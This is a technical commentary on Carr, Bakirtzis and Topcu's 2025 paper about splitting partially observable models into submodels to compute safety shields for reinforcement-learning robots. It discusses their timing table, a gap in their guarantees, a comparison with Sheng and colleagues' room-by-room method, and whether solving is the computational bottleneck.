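*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides larger versions of four of the tasks into submodels. It splits the maps for Obstacle and Refuel into quadrants. Evade and Intercept have a second moving robot, so each of the 16 combinations of the two robots' quadrants has its own submodel. The local shields for multi-agent systems divide the problem by agent instead of by area.

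Each submodel also contains the states just across its border that the robot can reach in one step. The submodel does not describe what happens after the robot gets there. Three kinds of information connect the pieces:

- Bad states stay bad in every submodel that contains them, including those just across a border.
- A submodel without the goal treats border states that lead towards it as its own goal.
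- A submodel that the robot enters from elsewhere assumes a generous set of possible entry states, taken from its neighbours.

The program can then compute all the local shields in parallel. During operation, each local shield tracks the possible states in its own area, and the robot may take only actions that all the relevant shields allow.

Carr and colleagues set a time limit of 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours) on a Xeon machine with 32 GB of memory. The table leaves out the smaller maps.

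| Task and grid | States, whole model | Time, whole model | States per submodel | Total time, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 16 × 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 101 | 1,504 s |
| Obstacle, 20 × 20 | 401 | timeout | 145 | 1,605 s |
| Refuel, 10 × 10 | 1,201 | 816 s | 651 | 150 s |
| Refuel, 16 × 16 | 4,609 | timeout | 1,235 | 860 s |
| Intercept, 10 × 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 4,705 | 450 s |
| Intercept, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | timeout | 10,032 | 4,601 s |
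| Evade, 8 × 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 2,501 | 213 s |
| Evade, 10 × 10 | 16,391 | timeout | 7,121 | 1,609 s |
| Evade, 16 × 16 | timeout | timeout | 14,501 | 9,601 s |

For every task, the largest map was solved only after splitting. On the largest maps that both methods could handle, splitting made synthesis four to seven times faster. The comparison is less reliable on the smallest maps because three of the four whole-model times are identical to those from the 2020 MacBook experiments, so they may not come from the Xeon machine.

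Carr and colleagues describe the gain from splitting the model as two orders of magnitude, but their table shows a smaller gain in the number of states. The largest Intercept model solved whole has 9,690 states, and the largest solved by splitting has 49,235, about five times as many. For Obstacle, the factor is 1.6. But every split computation succeeded, so the table does not show how large a model splitting could handle.

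Splitting can also leave a robot without a permitted action. Suppose a border runs between the two cells of the slippery corridor. The western shield allows a robot in cell 1 to go east, and the eastern shield allows a robot in cell 2 to go west. If the robot might be in either cell, there is no action that both shields allow. Carr and colleagues prove that permitted actions never lead to a bad state, but not that the robot always has a permitted action. A second fixpoint iteration, like the one Corsi and colleagues ran for their single-obstacle shields, would remove this weakness.

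An earlier paper, *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023), passes more information between the pieces. Its method starts with the room that contains the goal and computes that room's winning region. In a neighbouring room, exits then count as goals only if that region contains them, and the process continues backwards through the map. This prevents a room's shield from sending the robot through an exit already known to lie outside the next room's winning region. However, some rooms have to wait for others, so the program cannot compute them all at once.

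In Carr and colleagues' experiments, agents with split shields committed no violations. During training, they reached the goal in 75% of runs, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield. After training, both kinds of agent reached it in 95% of runs. Carr and colleagues chose the divisions by hand but suggest that a program could find them by looking for weakly connected parts of the model.

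### Is solving the limit here?

The 20 × 20 version of Obstacle has 401 states and, if it has as many transitions per state as the 8 × 8 version, about 2,600 transitions. A solver would finish almost instantly on a model this small if the robot knew its position. Neither the grid's resolution nor the automaton can explain the timeout, because the positions are already discrete and the rule needs no memory.

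Splitting the model into four submodels of 145 states each raised the total from 401 states to 580, because the submodels overlap at their borders. Even so, the submodels' shields took 27 minutes to compute, while the computation for the single model did not finish in 28 hours.

One objection is that the game is played over sets of these 401 states, not over the states themselves. If all but seven states look alike, as on the 8 × 8 map, there are more than 10¹¹⁸ such sets. On this view, the trouble is that the number of states grows before solving begins, much as an automaton grows when a program makes it deterministic.

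This objection fits the complete method, which must build the game over sets before solving it. Junges and colleagues do not report how long each step takes, so either could have caused the method's failures. The objection fits their other method less well, because that method never builds the game over sets. Its formula describes the original model and the safe sets already found. Its running times also do not consistently rise with the number of sets. A 7 × 7 version of Refuel with 7.4 × 10¹⁹ possible sets took 3 seconds, while Evade with 1.1 × 10⁸ took 142 seconds.

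The 2025 whole-model runs used this second method, so their timeouts most likely occurred during the search for strategies, which is part of solving. For rules about avoiding bad states, these runs are therefore the clearest published case of solving as the limit. But the distinction matters less here than for a grid or an automaton, because deciding whether a safe strategy exists under partial observation takes exponential time in the worst case, whatever the algorithm. A program can avoid writing out the sets, but on some models it will then take exponential time to search.

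The 16 × 16 version of Evade may be an exception. For the whole model, Carr and colleagues list a timeout for both the number of states and the time. Taken literally, this means the program never finished building even the original model. That would be surprising, since two robots on a 16 × 16 grid have only 65,536 pairs of positions, and the program did build a model of 49,235 states for Intercept.
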